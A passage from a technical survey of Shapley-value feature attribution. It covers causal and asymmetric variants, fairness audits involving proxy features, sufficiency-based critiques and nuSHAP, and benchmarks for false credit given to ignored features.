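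### Causal Shapley values

An ignored feature can also deserve credit because it influences a feature that the model uses. If a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, winter still lowers the prediction by making the weather colder. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, measure effects of this kind with a new value function:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=E\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

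Janzing and colleagues used the same expression but intervened on the program's inputs, which do not affect one another. Heskes and colleagues intervened on the real attributes, so setting one can change others.

Frye, Rowat and Feige had already proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional function but use only the orders in which known causes join before their effects. These scores satisfy efficiency, linearity and the game-level dummy property, but not symmetry. Causal Shapley values use all the orders, so they also satisfy symmetry.

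The earlier linear example shows how the two methods differ. The model returns the second feature and ignores the first, the correlation is 0.8 and the explained input is (1, 1). The table gives the score of the ignored feature, using the formulas of Heskes and colleagues:

| Why the features are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ignored feature causes the used one | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
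| The used feature causes the ignored one | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Each feature affects the other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first row, setting the ignored feature changes the expected output just as observing it does, so its causal score equals its conditional score. In the third row, setting the ignored feature does not affect the used feature, so the ignored feature's causal score is zero. The asymmetric method still gives it 0.4, because that method cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from two features that affect each other.

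Heskes and colleagues also divide each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the model's expected output when the feature takes its known value and the other unknown features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change because the feature alters that distribution. An ignored feature always has a direct effect of zero, so reporting the two parts separately shows that any credit it receives comes through other features. Marginal scores contain only direct effects.

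Their example with real data uses bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores explained both predictions in much the same way, mostly by temperature. The causal scores also credited the season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December. The model had access to the season, so this is not a strict case of an ignored feature, but the credit passes through temperature in the same way.

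Both methods require causal knowledge that the data alone may not provide. In *shapr* (2025), a software package that implements both, the user must supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups of related features have hidden common causes. If all the features are in one group with a hidden common cause, the causal scores equal the marginal ones and so also rely on off-manifold inputs. If the user instead assumes that all the features affect one another, the causal scores equal the conditional ones.

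Asymmetric scores can also change abruptly when a user adds a causal link with zero strength. For example, suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and all four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4. If the user then declares that the first feature comes before the second, the asymmetric scores jump to 0 and 1/2, although the data and the model haven't changed. Heskes and colleagues show that the causal scores stay at 1/4 each.

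### A protected attribute left out of the model

An auditor's judgment of a lender can depend on which of these scores the auditor uses. Suppose a lender removes race from its model, but the model still uses postcode, which is related to race. A non-zero conditional score for race could reveal that postcode acts as a proxy, and *Shapley Explanations* cites the same kind of case to explain why some researchers want conditional scores. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores in this way, but note that other tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies. However, a reader of the score could conclude that the model uses race directly, which is the danger Sundararajan and Najmi described.

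An experiment by Frye and colleagues shows why a score of zero can also mislead. They trained a neural network on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They then trained it further, penalizing it for changing its output when the person's recorded sex changed. The new model matched the original's accuracy and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while its conditional score stayed close to the original model's.

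Frye and colleagues say that two models that behave identically on the data have the same gender bias. If bias means a difference in outcomes between men and women, they are right, and the marginal score would not reflect it. But the conditional score does not show that the second network had learned to reconstruct a person's sex. It could also be high because occupation and working hours predict income and are related to sex. In a similar census model, Frye, Rowat and Feige found that sex had the highest asymmetric score of any feature, although its ordinary conditional score was fairly small. They explain that sex is informative about marital status, occupation and working hours, which entered the coalition after it.

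A small example shows which checks distinguish a model that uses a feature directly from one that uses a proxy for it. Half of the applicants belong to group 0 and half to group 1. There are two postcodes, also numbered 0 and 1, and 80% of each group lives in the postcode with the same number as the group. The table compares three lending models and gives the scores for an applicant from group 1 who lives in postcode 1. An output of 1 means approval, and 0.5 means a 50% chance of approval.

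| Model's output | Conditional score of group | Change in output when only the recorded group changes from 0 to 1 | Gap in average output between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.15 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of group and postcode | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Group | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional score is positive for all three models, so an auditor cannot use it to tell whether a model uses the group directly. It also understates the third model's direct use of the group, giving postcode a score of 0.15 although the model ignores postcode.

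The first check, as in Datta and colleagues' hiring example, is to change only the recorded group and run the model again. If the output doesn't change for any combination of the other inputs, the model does not use the group directly. This check is unnecessary if the group isn't an input. The second check is to compare the average predictions for the two groups. If the model does not use the group directly, any gap must come through its other inputs.

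To find the proxy, the auditor can randomize the suspected inputs, separately and together, and see whether the gap shrinks. For the first model in the table, randomizing the postcode removes the gap.

The second check also identifies some false alarms. In the earlier example with three features, the model returned $x_1$, and the third feature scored 1/6 although it was independent of $x_1$. If the third feature were a protected attribute, the auditor would find no gap, because the average prediction would be the same for all its values.

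These checks locate an influence but do not show whether it is acceptable. Frye, Rowat and Feige use a definition of fairness that allows a protected attribute to affect a decision only through approved variables, such as the ability to lift heavy weights in a removals job. An auditor can apply this definition by adding lifting ability to the game before gender. If the hiring program uses only lifting ability, gender then adds nothing, although averaging over both orders could give it a non-zero conditional score. If gender still adds something once lifting ability is known, the auditor should look for direct use or for another proxy. Someone must still decide which variables to approve, based on the law and the demands of the job.

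## The view that choosing between conditional and marginal values is not enough

Most researchers who disagree about ignored features still expect some value function to give the right scores, at least for some purposes. Others doubt that choosing between the conditional and marginal functions is enough. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that each function avoids the other's fault but introduces its own, and that Shapley's rule suits only models that add up the effects of their features. João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues object that both functions can credit a feature that had no part in deciding a prediction, even when the features are independent and the two functions agree.

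### A fault in each value function

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal values a "catch-22". To use the conditional function, an analyst must model how the features are related, which the trained model does not show. The analyst must also decide which features count as players, which can change every feature's score.

Their example has three features, A, B and C, where C always equals B. For a numerical version, let A and B be independent with mean 0, let the model return $x_Ax_B$, and let all three features equal 1 in the explained input. The conditional value is 1 when A and at least one of B and C are known, and 0 otherwise.

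| Players | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | not a player |
| A, B and C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

With three players, A adds 1 unless it joins first, which it does in only a third of the orders. A therefore gains credit, and B and C together get less than B got alone, although the model and its predictions have not changed. If B were a sensitive attribute and C a harmless-looking feature that always matched it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers if only one included C.

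Kumar and colleagues consider the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye, Rowat and Feige as a remedy. If B causes C, the method uses only the orders with B before C, and C scores zero. Kumar and colleagues state that A and B then keep the scores they had without C. That does not hold in this example if the three remaining orders have equal weight, because A still scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. They also see the method's heavy dependence on how much the analyst knows about causes as a significant limitation.

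The marginal function does not need this knowledge, but it uses off-manifold inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses. The resulting scores make the models look fair.

Choosing between the conditional and marginal functions does not remove the faults of either. Chen and colleagues hold that the right function depends on the analyst's purpose, and they do not regard the need to choose as a fatal flaw. If the two functions serve different purposes, the need to choose is not a defect. But a lender explaining its own model with the marginal function still needs outputs for impossible applicants, and a biologist studying genes with the conditional function still has to estimate conditional distributions. The second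 objection, about additivity, also remains, because it applies even when both functions give the same scores.

### Models that do not add up their features

Additivity is the part of Shapley's linearity axiom that concerns the sum of two games. Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls additivity "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the dummy axiom.

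Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as one that gives every dummy player zero and divides the total equally among the other players. In the earlier model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, with independent features and the input (1, 1, 1), Shapley's rule gives the features scores of 1, 2 and 3, while the equal-division rule gives each of them 2. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity makes Shapley's scores informative here, but argue that for other models Shapley's rule can be as uninformative as equal division is for this one.

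Their main example is a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with mean 0. The value of a subset $S$ is

$$v(S)=\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S}E[X_j]$$

Every $E[X_j]$ is 0, so the value is 0 unless all the features are known. Only the last feature to join adds anything, and what it adds is the whole prediction. Each feature is last in $1/d$ of the orders, so every feature has the same score:

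$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)}{d}$$

For the input (10, 1, 0.1), the prediction is 1 and each feature gets a score of 1/3. Raising the first feature by 1 would raise the prediction to 1.1, while raising the third by 1 would raise it to 11. The equal scores don't show which change would have the largest effect.

The equal scores have a sensible meaning. Replacing any one of the three features with its average would reduce the prediction to 0, so each is equally necessary for the difference from the average. The result also depends on the means being zero. If two independent features have mean 1 and the input is (3, 2), the scores are 3 and 2. However, many analysts center their data before training, so zero means are not rare.

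Shapley values can mislead in a similar way when a model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues take $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $X$ is a standard normal variable. The average output is 0 and the output at $x=1$ is 2, so the feature scores 2. This is the model's highest output, so any change to $x$ would lower it. But someone who saw the positive score and knew that 1 is above average might try to raise $x$ further. The choice between conditional and marginal values doesn't cause this problem, because both give the same score when there is only one feature.

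Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. Suppose that a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people tend to cite the temperature, because it was necessary, whereas either mutation alone would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues think that dividing the outcome additively among the three factors conflicts with this preference. Shapley's rule still gives the temperature more credit, though. If each factor is present half the time, independently of the others, the temperature scores 11/24 and each mutation 1/12.

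### Features that did not decide the prediction

Marques-Silva, Huang and their co-authors base their critique on sufficiency. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if every input that shares the explained input's values on that set gets the same prediction. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A feature is locally irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk (Marques-Silva, 2026), gives an equivalent condition, which is that the feature belongs to no minimal set of features whose change could alter the prediction.

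Local irrelevance is a weaker condition than being ignored by the model, because a feature that the model uses can still be locally irrelevant for some inputs. An ignored feature is locally irrelevant for every input, because removing it from a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient. Conversely, a classifier ignores any feature that is locally irrelevant for every input. If changing a feature alone ever changed the prediction, that feature would be relevant at that input.

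For example, a lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. Half of the applicants have a high income, half have a guarantor, and the two are independent. The model is $x_1$ OR $x_2$, and the explained input is (1, 0), an applicant with a high income and no guarantor. High income is sufficient for approval, so the only minimal sufficient set contains income alone, and the missing guarantor is locally irrelevant.

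The conditional and marginal functions agree because the features are independent. The expected output is 3/4 with nothing known, 1 with income known, 1/2 with the missing guarantor known, and 1 with both known. The scores are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_1&=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{3}{4}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\right)=\frac{3}{8}\\
\phi_2&=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}-\frac{3}{4}\right)+\frac{1}{2}(1-1)=-\frac{1}{8}
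\end{aligned}$$

A baseline function does not always give the guarantor a score of zero either. It does when the reference input is (0, 0), but when the reference is (0, 1), an applicant with a low income and a guarantor, income gets 1/2 and the guarantor gets −1/2.

A locally irrelevant feature can even outrank the one that settles the prediction. Marques-Silva gives a decision tree with two binary features and a third that can be 0, 1 or 2. It returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$ and $x_3=1$, it returns 4 or 7, depending on $x_2$. Otherwise it returns 0. For the input (1, 1, 2), the prediction is 1 and the first feature alone is sufficient for it. A second tree differs only in returning 2 or 3 in place of 4 or 7. With all twelve inputs equally likely, the scores are:

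| Outputs when $x_1=0$ and $x_3=1$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 7 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.5 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.278 | 0.028 | −0.222 |

In the first tree, the deciding feature scores zero because its contributions cancel. If it joins first, it lowers the expected output from 1.42 to 1, and if it joins just after $x_3$, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The two trees give the same output whenever $x_1=1$, so the change in the scores comes entirely from inputs where the deciding feature has a different value than in the explained input.

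Marques-Silva also reports counts for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables. In 99.67% of them, a locally irrelevant feature has a nonzero score for at least one input. In 61.72%, such a feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% it has the largest score for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs and is counted if the problem occurs for any of them, so these percentages are higher than the share of individual predictions affected. For example, an irrelevant feature has the largest score in 1,664 of the 1,048,576 pairs of a function and an input, or about 0.16%. The counts also give every function equal weight, but trained models are not a random selection of functions.

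Critics could call the trees artificial because they treat class labels as amounts. If 4 and 7 were codes for categories, their average would mean nothing. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, answer this objection with regression models, whose outputs are real amounts. Two outputs then count as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Their simplest model has two binary features and a parameter $\alpha$ that can be any number except 0:

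| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1-6\alpha$ |
| 0 | 1 | $1+2\alpha$ |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the first feature is sufficient and the second is locally irrelevant. The expected output is $1-\alpha$ when neither feature is known, 1 when only the first is known, $1+\alpha$ when only the second is known, and 1 when both are known. The first feature adds $\alpha$ if it is revealed first and $-\alpha$ if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0. The second feature adds $2\alpha$ if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large.

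Létoffé and colleagues then construct models with the same expected values but a continuous range of outputs. One is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. Researchers use this property to make models resistant to small malicious changes. Another can be differentiated any number of times. They also prove that for any number of features from four up, there is a Boolean classifier and an input for which a locally irrelevant feature receives the largest score. These results show that neither continuity nor smoothness prevents the problem, but they don't establish how often it arises in models trained on real data.

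### Whether such a score breaks an axiom

None of these scores violates either dummy property. In the lending example, learning that the applicant has no guarantor lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2 when income is unknown, so the guarantor is not a dummy in the game. Adding a guarantor would also change the decision for an applicant with a low income, so the model uses this feature and the model-level dummy property does not require a score of zero.

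The critics accept the first of these points. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) state that Shapley's axioms hold whatever value function an analyst chooses. They object that the scores do not mean what users have been led to expect, and they blame the use of expected outputs. Marques-Silva quotes a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of Shapley values for explaining classifiers, which states that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" is assigned zero. A reader could take "the prediction" to mean the single prediction being explained, in which case the guarantor should score zero.

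A defender can reply that the score of −1/8 is useful information. The applicant was approved despite having no guarantor, and the negative score reflects that disadvantage. In the first tree, knowing that $x_3=2$ rules out the outputs of 4 and 7, which accounts for much of the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average of 1.42. Both scores correctly describe how the prediction differs from the average. But they are a poor guide to which feature values guaranteed the prediction, and the first tree's score of zero for $x_1$ would seriously mislead someone who wanted to know that.

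Sufficiency also has a weakness, because it depends on the model's output for every possible input, including off-manifold ones. In the earlier insurance example, a licence holder under 16 cannot exist, but the model's output for one affects whether age is relevant to an older driver's prediction, just as it affected the marginal scores. If the model would return 500 dollars, the licence alone is sufficient for the older driver's prediction, and age is locally irrelevant. If it would return 0, age is relevant.

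### A value function based on sufficiency

Marques-Silva and his co-authors keep Shapley's formula and replace the expected output. Their first attempt used the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the known features are fixed. This removes the problem in the two trees, since $x_1$ alone determines whether the output is 1. It does not help in the lending example, where an approval already has the value 1 and the probability of approval is the expected output. The later version allows only two values:

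$$v_{\text{suf}}(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A feature contributes 1 when it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from a measure of voting power that Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, which credits a voter for turning losing coalitions into winning ones.

Under this function, a locally irrelevant feature never contributes anything, so it scores zero. An ignored feature also scores zero, however strongly it correlates with the others, because the definition uses no data distribution. A relevant feature always scores above zero, because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set and no contribution can be negative.

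The table compares the new scores with those based on expected output. In the last row, the features can vary widely and the tolerance is small.

| Model and input | Scores from expected output | Scores from sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ at (1, 0) | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 |
| First decision tree at (1, 1, 2) | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Beetle with the right temperature and both mutations | 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
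| $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The correction has drawbacks. The new scores always add up to 1, so they no longer divide the predicted amount. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a missing guarantor counted against an applicant. In the linear model, changing any feature can change the output, so only the full set is sufficient and the three features score the same despite their different coefficients. Kumar and colleagues used this same equal division to show what goes wrong without additivity. Their product model also keeps its three equal scores of 1/3. The new function suits classifiers, where one can ask what guaranteed a decision, much better than regression models, where one usually asks how much each feature contributed.

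Other researchers have responded to the same examples by abandoning Shapley values for other measures. Marques-Silva and colleagues mention proposals from groups led by Biradar and by Yu, and object that these measures are not Shapley values and can also give unsatisfactory results.

### nuSHAP and its tests

The corrected scores are hard to compute because proving that a set of features is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample. Automated reasoning software can do this for some models, but it works poorly on very complex ones, and estimating the scores takes many such checks. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore built nuSHAP, a prototype that checks sufficiency only within a sample of inputs. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. Each check takes time proportional to the number of features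 times the number of sampled inputs.

The program then estimates the scores from random orders of the features, using enough orders to keep each estimate within a chosen error with a chosen probability (0.0015 and 98.5% in the tests). A feature that is irrelevant within the sample contributes 0 in every order, so its estimated score is exactly zero.

That guarantee covers the sample, not the model. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge this, describing such explanations as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". So an ignored feature can still receive credit. In the example with two features that are always equal, the model returns $x_1$, and the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). If these points are the sample, either feature alone is sufficient at (1, 1), so each again receives half of the credit, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

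An illustration in Marques-Silva's talk has the same weakness. The sample has seven inputs with four binary features:

| Output | Inputs in the sample |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0000, 0010, 0011, 0110 |
| 1 | 1000, 1100, 1111 |

The explained input is 1111. The first feature is sufficient within the sample. So are the second and fourth together, because no other input in the sample has both equal to 1. The resulting scores are 2/3 for the first feature, 1/6 each for the second and fourth, and 0 for the third. But a model that returns the first feature would produce all seven outputs, and if that is the model, the second and fourth features have nonzero scores even though the model ignores them.

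Rare values are a problem here too. If each of the explained input's $n$ values is unique in the sample, every feature is sufficient by itself and scores $1/n$, as in the exact-matching example of Sundararajan and Najmi. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user treat nearby values as equal. This resembles smoothing, and the user must similarly choose how close the values need to be.

An analyst can enlarge the sample by running the model on artificial inputs. Adding 0101, for which the model outputs 0, to the seven inputs would show that the second and fourth features are not sufficient. But many artificial inputs are off-manifold, so an analyst choosing a sample still has to choose between realistic inputs and faithfulness to the model.

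Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP library on ten tabular data sets and MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They explained 50 predictions per tabular data set and 20 for MNIST. The models included logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbor classifiers, boosted trees and a neural network. Both programs used the same sample, which the researchers recorded while SHAP ran. nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven data sets and slower on five. On MNIST it averaged 49 seconds per prediction, compared with 281 for SHAP.

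They compared the two rankings of features using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top. The average overlap was 0.84 for the iris data set (4 features), 0.37 for the adult census data set (14 features), 0.05 for coil2000 (85 features) and 0.0 for MNIST. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests.

Part of this evidence may come from the measure itself. They note with surprise that the overlap is never 1. In its basic form, cut off after the top $k$ features, the measure is

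$$(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{d-1}A_d$$

where $A_d$ is the share of features that the two top-$d$ lists have in common. With their settings of $p=0.5$ and $k=5$, two identical rankings would score $1-0.5^5$, or about 0.97. With only four features, they would score about 0.94. The highest overlaps reported for two small data sets, corral and mux6, are 0.97, and the highest for iris is 0.94. If the software used this form, the two programs agreed completely on some predictions.

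The low averages for the larger data sets reflect a real disagreement between the two programs, but they do not show which program was right. The programs use different value functions, so their rankings should often differ even if neither makes an error. The tests did not check either ranking against an independently obtained correct answer, or measure whether people made better decisions with one than with the other. Marques-Silva presented the same results in July 2026 and described nuSHAP as still a prototype.

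## Whether Shapley values can serve as a ground truth

Researchers often check an explanation method by comparing its scores with Shapley values, which they accept as the correct answer, or ground truth. Whether Shapley values are suitable for this depends on what the scores are meant to measure.

| What the Shapley values stand for | What a nonzero score for an ignored feature means |
|---|---|
| The numbers a faster program should reproduce | Nothing is wrong, as long as the program and its target use the same value function |
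| Which inputs the model uses | The standard is wrong |
| Which features matter in the world | The score may be right or wrong, depending on how the feature relates to the outcome |

### A target for faster approximations

Exact Shapley values take too long to calculate in many commercial systems. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* covers fraud detection and similar work, where an explanation has to appear within milliseconds. The researchers trained a second model to return all of an input's scores in one step. To check these fast scores, they ran KernelSHAP with a large sample of subsets and called the result the ground truth. They tested eight versions of the Shapley value this way, using the same version for the reference each time. The fast scores agreed best with the reference on top-ranked features when the baseline was zeros, recovering about 90% of the top three.

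The reference must match the version of Shapley values being approximated; otherwise the comparison would mix approximation errors with differences in definition. But a perfect match doesn't show which features the model uses. In the earlier linear example with a correlation of 0.8, the exact conditional scores are 0.4 for the ignored feature and 0.6 for the used one. A fast program that returns these scores has zero error, although it credits an ignored feature. A program that returns 0 and 1, which correctly divides credit by use, has a mean squared error of 0.16.

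A KernelSHAP reference can also contain sampling error, in which case a fast program that correctly returns zero may appear to be wrong.

Scores that match the target also may not help anyone. In the same project, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets. Each participant saw some cases with scores and some without. None of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, but seeing scores made people more confident. Common numerical measures of quality, such as how few features receive most of the credit, poorly predicted how clear people found the scores.

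### Observation bias and structural bias

Once an analyst has chosen the conditional function as the target, estimated scores can miss it for two reasons. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, separate them by asking what the same method would return with unlimited data. Let $\hat v_N$ be the value function estimated from $N$ rows, $\hat v_\infty$ its limit as the number of rows grows, and $v$ the true conditional function. Then

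$$\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(v)=\left[\phi(\hat v_N)-\phi(\hat v_\infty)\right]+\left[\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\phi(v)\right]$$

The first bracket is the observation bias, which comes from having too few rows. The second is the structural bias, which comes from a wrong assumption and remains however many rows the analyst collects. Reducing one often increases the other, because a simpler assumption needs less data but may fit the data badly.

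Their example of observation bias is a model $f=10x_2$ with two independent features, each with mean 0. The explained input (5, 1) is the only one of 100 rows with $x_1=5$. As in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of a rare row, exact matching gives the ignored feature, $x_1$, about half of the credit, or 5. The true conditional score of $x_1$ is 0, so the whole 5 is observation bias.

To illustrate structural bias, Zhao and colleagues take two features that record the same quantity in different units, with $x_1=2x_2$. The models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ make identical predictions on all real data. At the input (2, 1), both return 21. If both features average zero, the marginal scores are 20 and 1 for one model and 2 and 19 for the other. The conditional scores are 10.5 each for both models, because either feature's value determines the other's. Zhao and colleagues count the difference as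 an error in the marginal scores.

That verdict depends on their choice of ground truth. They say they want scores that are true to the data. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.8, their formula assigns structural biases of −0.4 and 0.4 to the marginal scores of 0 and 1. The first score is correctly 0 in the sense that the model does not use the first feature, but the formula counts it as an error of −0.4. An auditor who took the marginal scores as the truth would find an error of the same size in the conditional scores. The decomposition is useful for locating errors after someone has chosen a value function, but it cannot be used to choose one.

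Zhao and colleagues also tested the two biases on real data, using boosted trees that predicted bicycle rentals and census incomes. The census data had one column for hours worked per week and another for the same quantity in minutes. The baseline and marginal scores credited only hours, which suggests that the trained model did not use minutes. Zhao and colleagues estimated the conditional scores with a surrogate, a second model trained to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs. These scores credited both columns, but unequally. The two columns carry the same information, so the surrogate had errors too.

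In another experiment they added a column of random noise, independent of everything else. Its values came from a distribution centered on 0 in 99.9% of rows and on 10 in the rest. When they explained predictions for rows with the rare high values, the surrogate gave the noise column a large score, even after training on all 32,561 rows of the census training set. The true conditional score is zero for a column that the model ignores and that is independent of the other features, so the large score is an error under the conditional standard too.

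The structural bias of the marginal function is harder to measure because the true conditional function is unknown. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognize off-manifold inputs. It flagged 54% of the marginal function's inputs in the bicycle data and 45% in the census data. These rates measure how often the marginal function uses off-manifold inputs, but not how much those inputs change a score, which also depends on what the model returns for them.

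### Zero scores for features the model uses

An auditor who wants to know which features a model uses can avoid false credit by calculating exact marginal or baseline Shapley values, which give any ignored feature a score of zero. But *Null importance* points out that a feature the model uses can also score zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. The paper adds that research on causal Shapley values has not established a general condition that rules out cancellation, or shown that cancellation is common in practice.

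A used feature can also score zero without any cancellation. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is zero whenever its value equals its average. Suppose a lender's model adds 2 dollars to the loan for every dollar of income, and the average income is 50,000 dollars. An applicant who earns 50,000 dollars gets a score of zero for income, even though entering 60,000 dollars instead would raise the loan by 20,000 dollars. The score is correct as a comparison with the average applicant, but it does not show that the model does not use income.

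A feature that the model uses also has a baseline score of zero if its value is the same in the reference input and the explained input, as in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$. If the reference applicant has an income of 50,000 dollars, income gets no credit in the explanation of any applicant who earns that amount.

Scoring many applicants solves the problem in the linear model, since few people have exactly the average income, but it does not work for every model. Suppose two binary features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. A model that returns 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise uses both features. At the input (0, 0), the marginal value is 0 with neither feature known, 1/2 with one known and 0 with both known. Each feature adds 1/2 if it joins first and −1/2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is zero. The same is true at (1, 1), so both features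 score zero for every input in the data.

The earlier check, which changes only the feature and runs the model again, is more direct. However, an unchanged output shows only that the feature had no effect for the inputs and values tried.

### Benchmarks with known irrelevant features

Testing an explanation program for false credit requires knowing which features the model does not use, and designing the data is not enough to establish this. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the center and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that correctly left out the central objects would have scored lower on a benchmark that treated them as relevant.

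Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of a network by hand. The input images contain patches of several colors on a plain background, and the network counts the pixels of each color to find the most common one. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Every pixel in a colored patch affects the count equally, raising the score of its own color and lowering the scores of the others. Background pixels have no effect.

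The researchers measured precision, the share of an explanation's credit that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the amount of credit that the relevant pixels receive. They combined these into an F1 score and set the passing mark at 0.5. They tested DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks that passes contributions backwards through the layers. It passed when they ignored the sign of the credit but failed when they scored positive and negative credit separately, so it found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

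Integrated Gradients failed with a black reference image and passed with a reference in the true background color. The pass does not show that the method can identify pixels the network does not use, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's difference from the reference. With a background-colored reference, that difference is zero for every background pixel, so these pixels score zero even in a network that uses them.

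In *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues took the opposite approach and built irrelevant features for an already trained network. They started with an image of random noise and added two small patches. They adjusted the pixels of one patch until it activated a chosen output, such as a class of object, and adjusted the other patch to activate a different output while leaving the chosen one unchanged, whether or not the first patch was present. The second patch should then be irrelevant to the chosen output. They generated 1,000 such images and recorded how much credit each method gave the irrelevant patch.

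| Method | Credit for the irrelevant patch (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbations, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction | 0.047 |
| GradCAM, which uses activity in a late layer | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

Khakzar and colleagues define the measure as the irrelevant patch's credit relative to the total, but DeepSHAP's result is above 1, so it is safer to use the figures to rank the methods than to read them as percentages. They conclude that DeepSHAP breaks the dummy axiom in practice and suspect its backward pass is the cause, since other gradient-based methods also did badly.

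The experiment does not quite prove that. The patches were only approximately irrelevant, since removing patches to check the design changed the output by about 7% on average. The design also tests the patch as a whole, whereas DeepSHAP scores individual pixels. Suppose the irrelevant patch has two pixels. The model returns 1 when the relevant patch is present, and adds another 1 if exactly one of the two pixels is present with it. Adding or removing both pixels together never changes the output. But if the two pixels and the relevant patch are three separate players, the exact baseline Shapley values are −1/6 for each pixel and 4/3 for the relevant patch. Exact Shapley values would therefore also fail this test, even though they satisfy every axiom.

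Neither benchmark included exact Shapley values or the conditional function. Both benchmarks show that fast programs can misplace credit in image models, which is a reason to test the software as well as the theory.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check the tests that researchers use when the correct explanation is unknown. These tests measure how the output changes as pixels are added or removed in order of their scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked explanation methods by each test and compared each ranking with the true ranking. For a test that adds pixels, the rank correlation was 0.42. It fell to 0.02 when they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colors, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. A large change in the output may mean only that the altered image was unfamiliar to the network.

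### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Even if every score is an exact account of one model, a second model trained on the same data may have different scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when features are correlated:

- Faithful. If one feature has a higher score than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
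- Stable. The ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete. The ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

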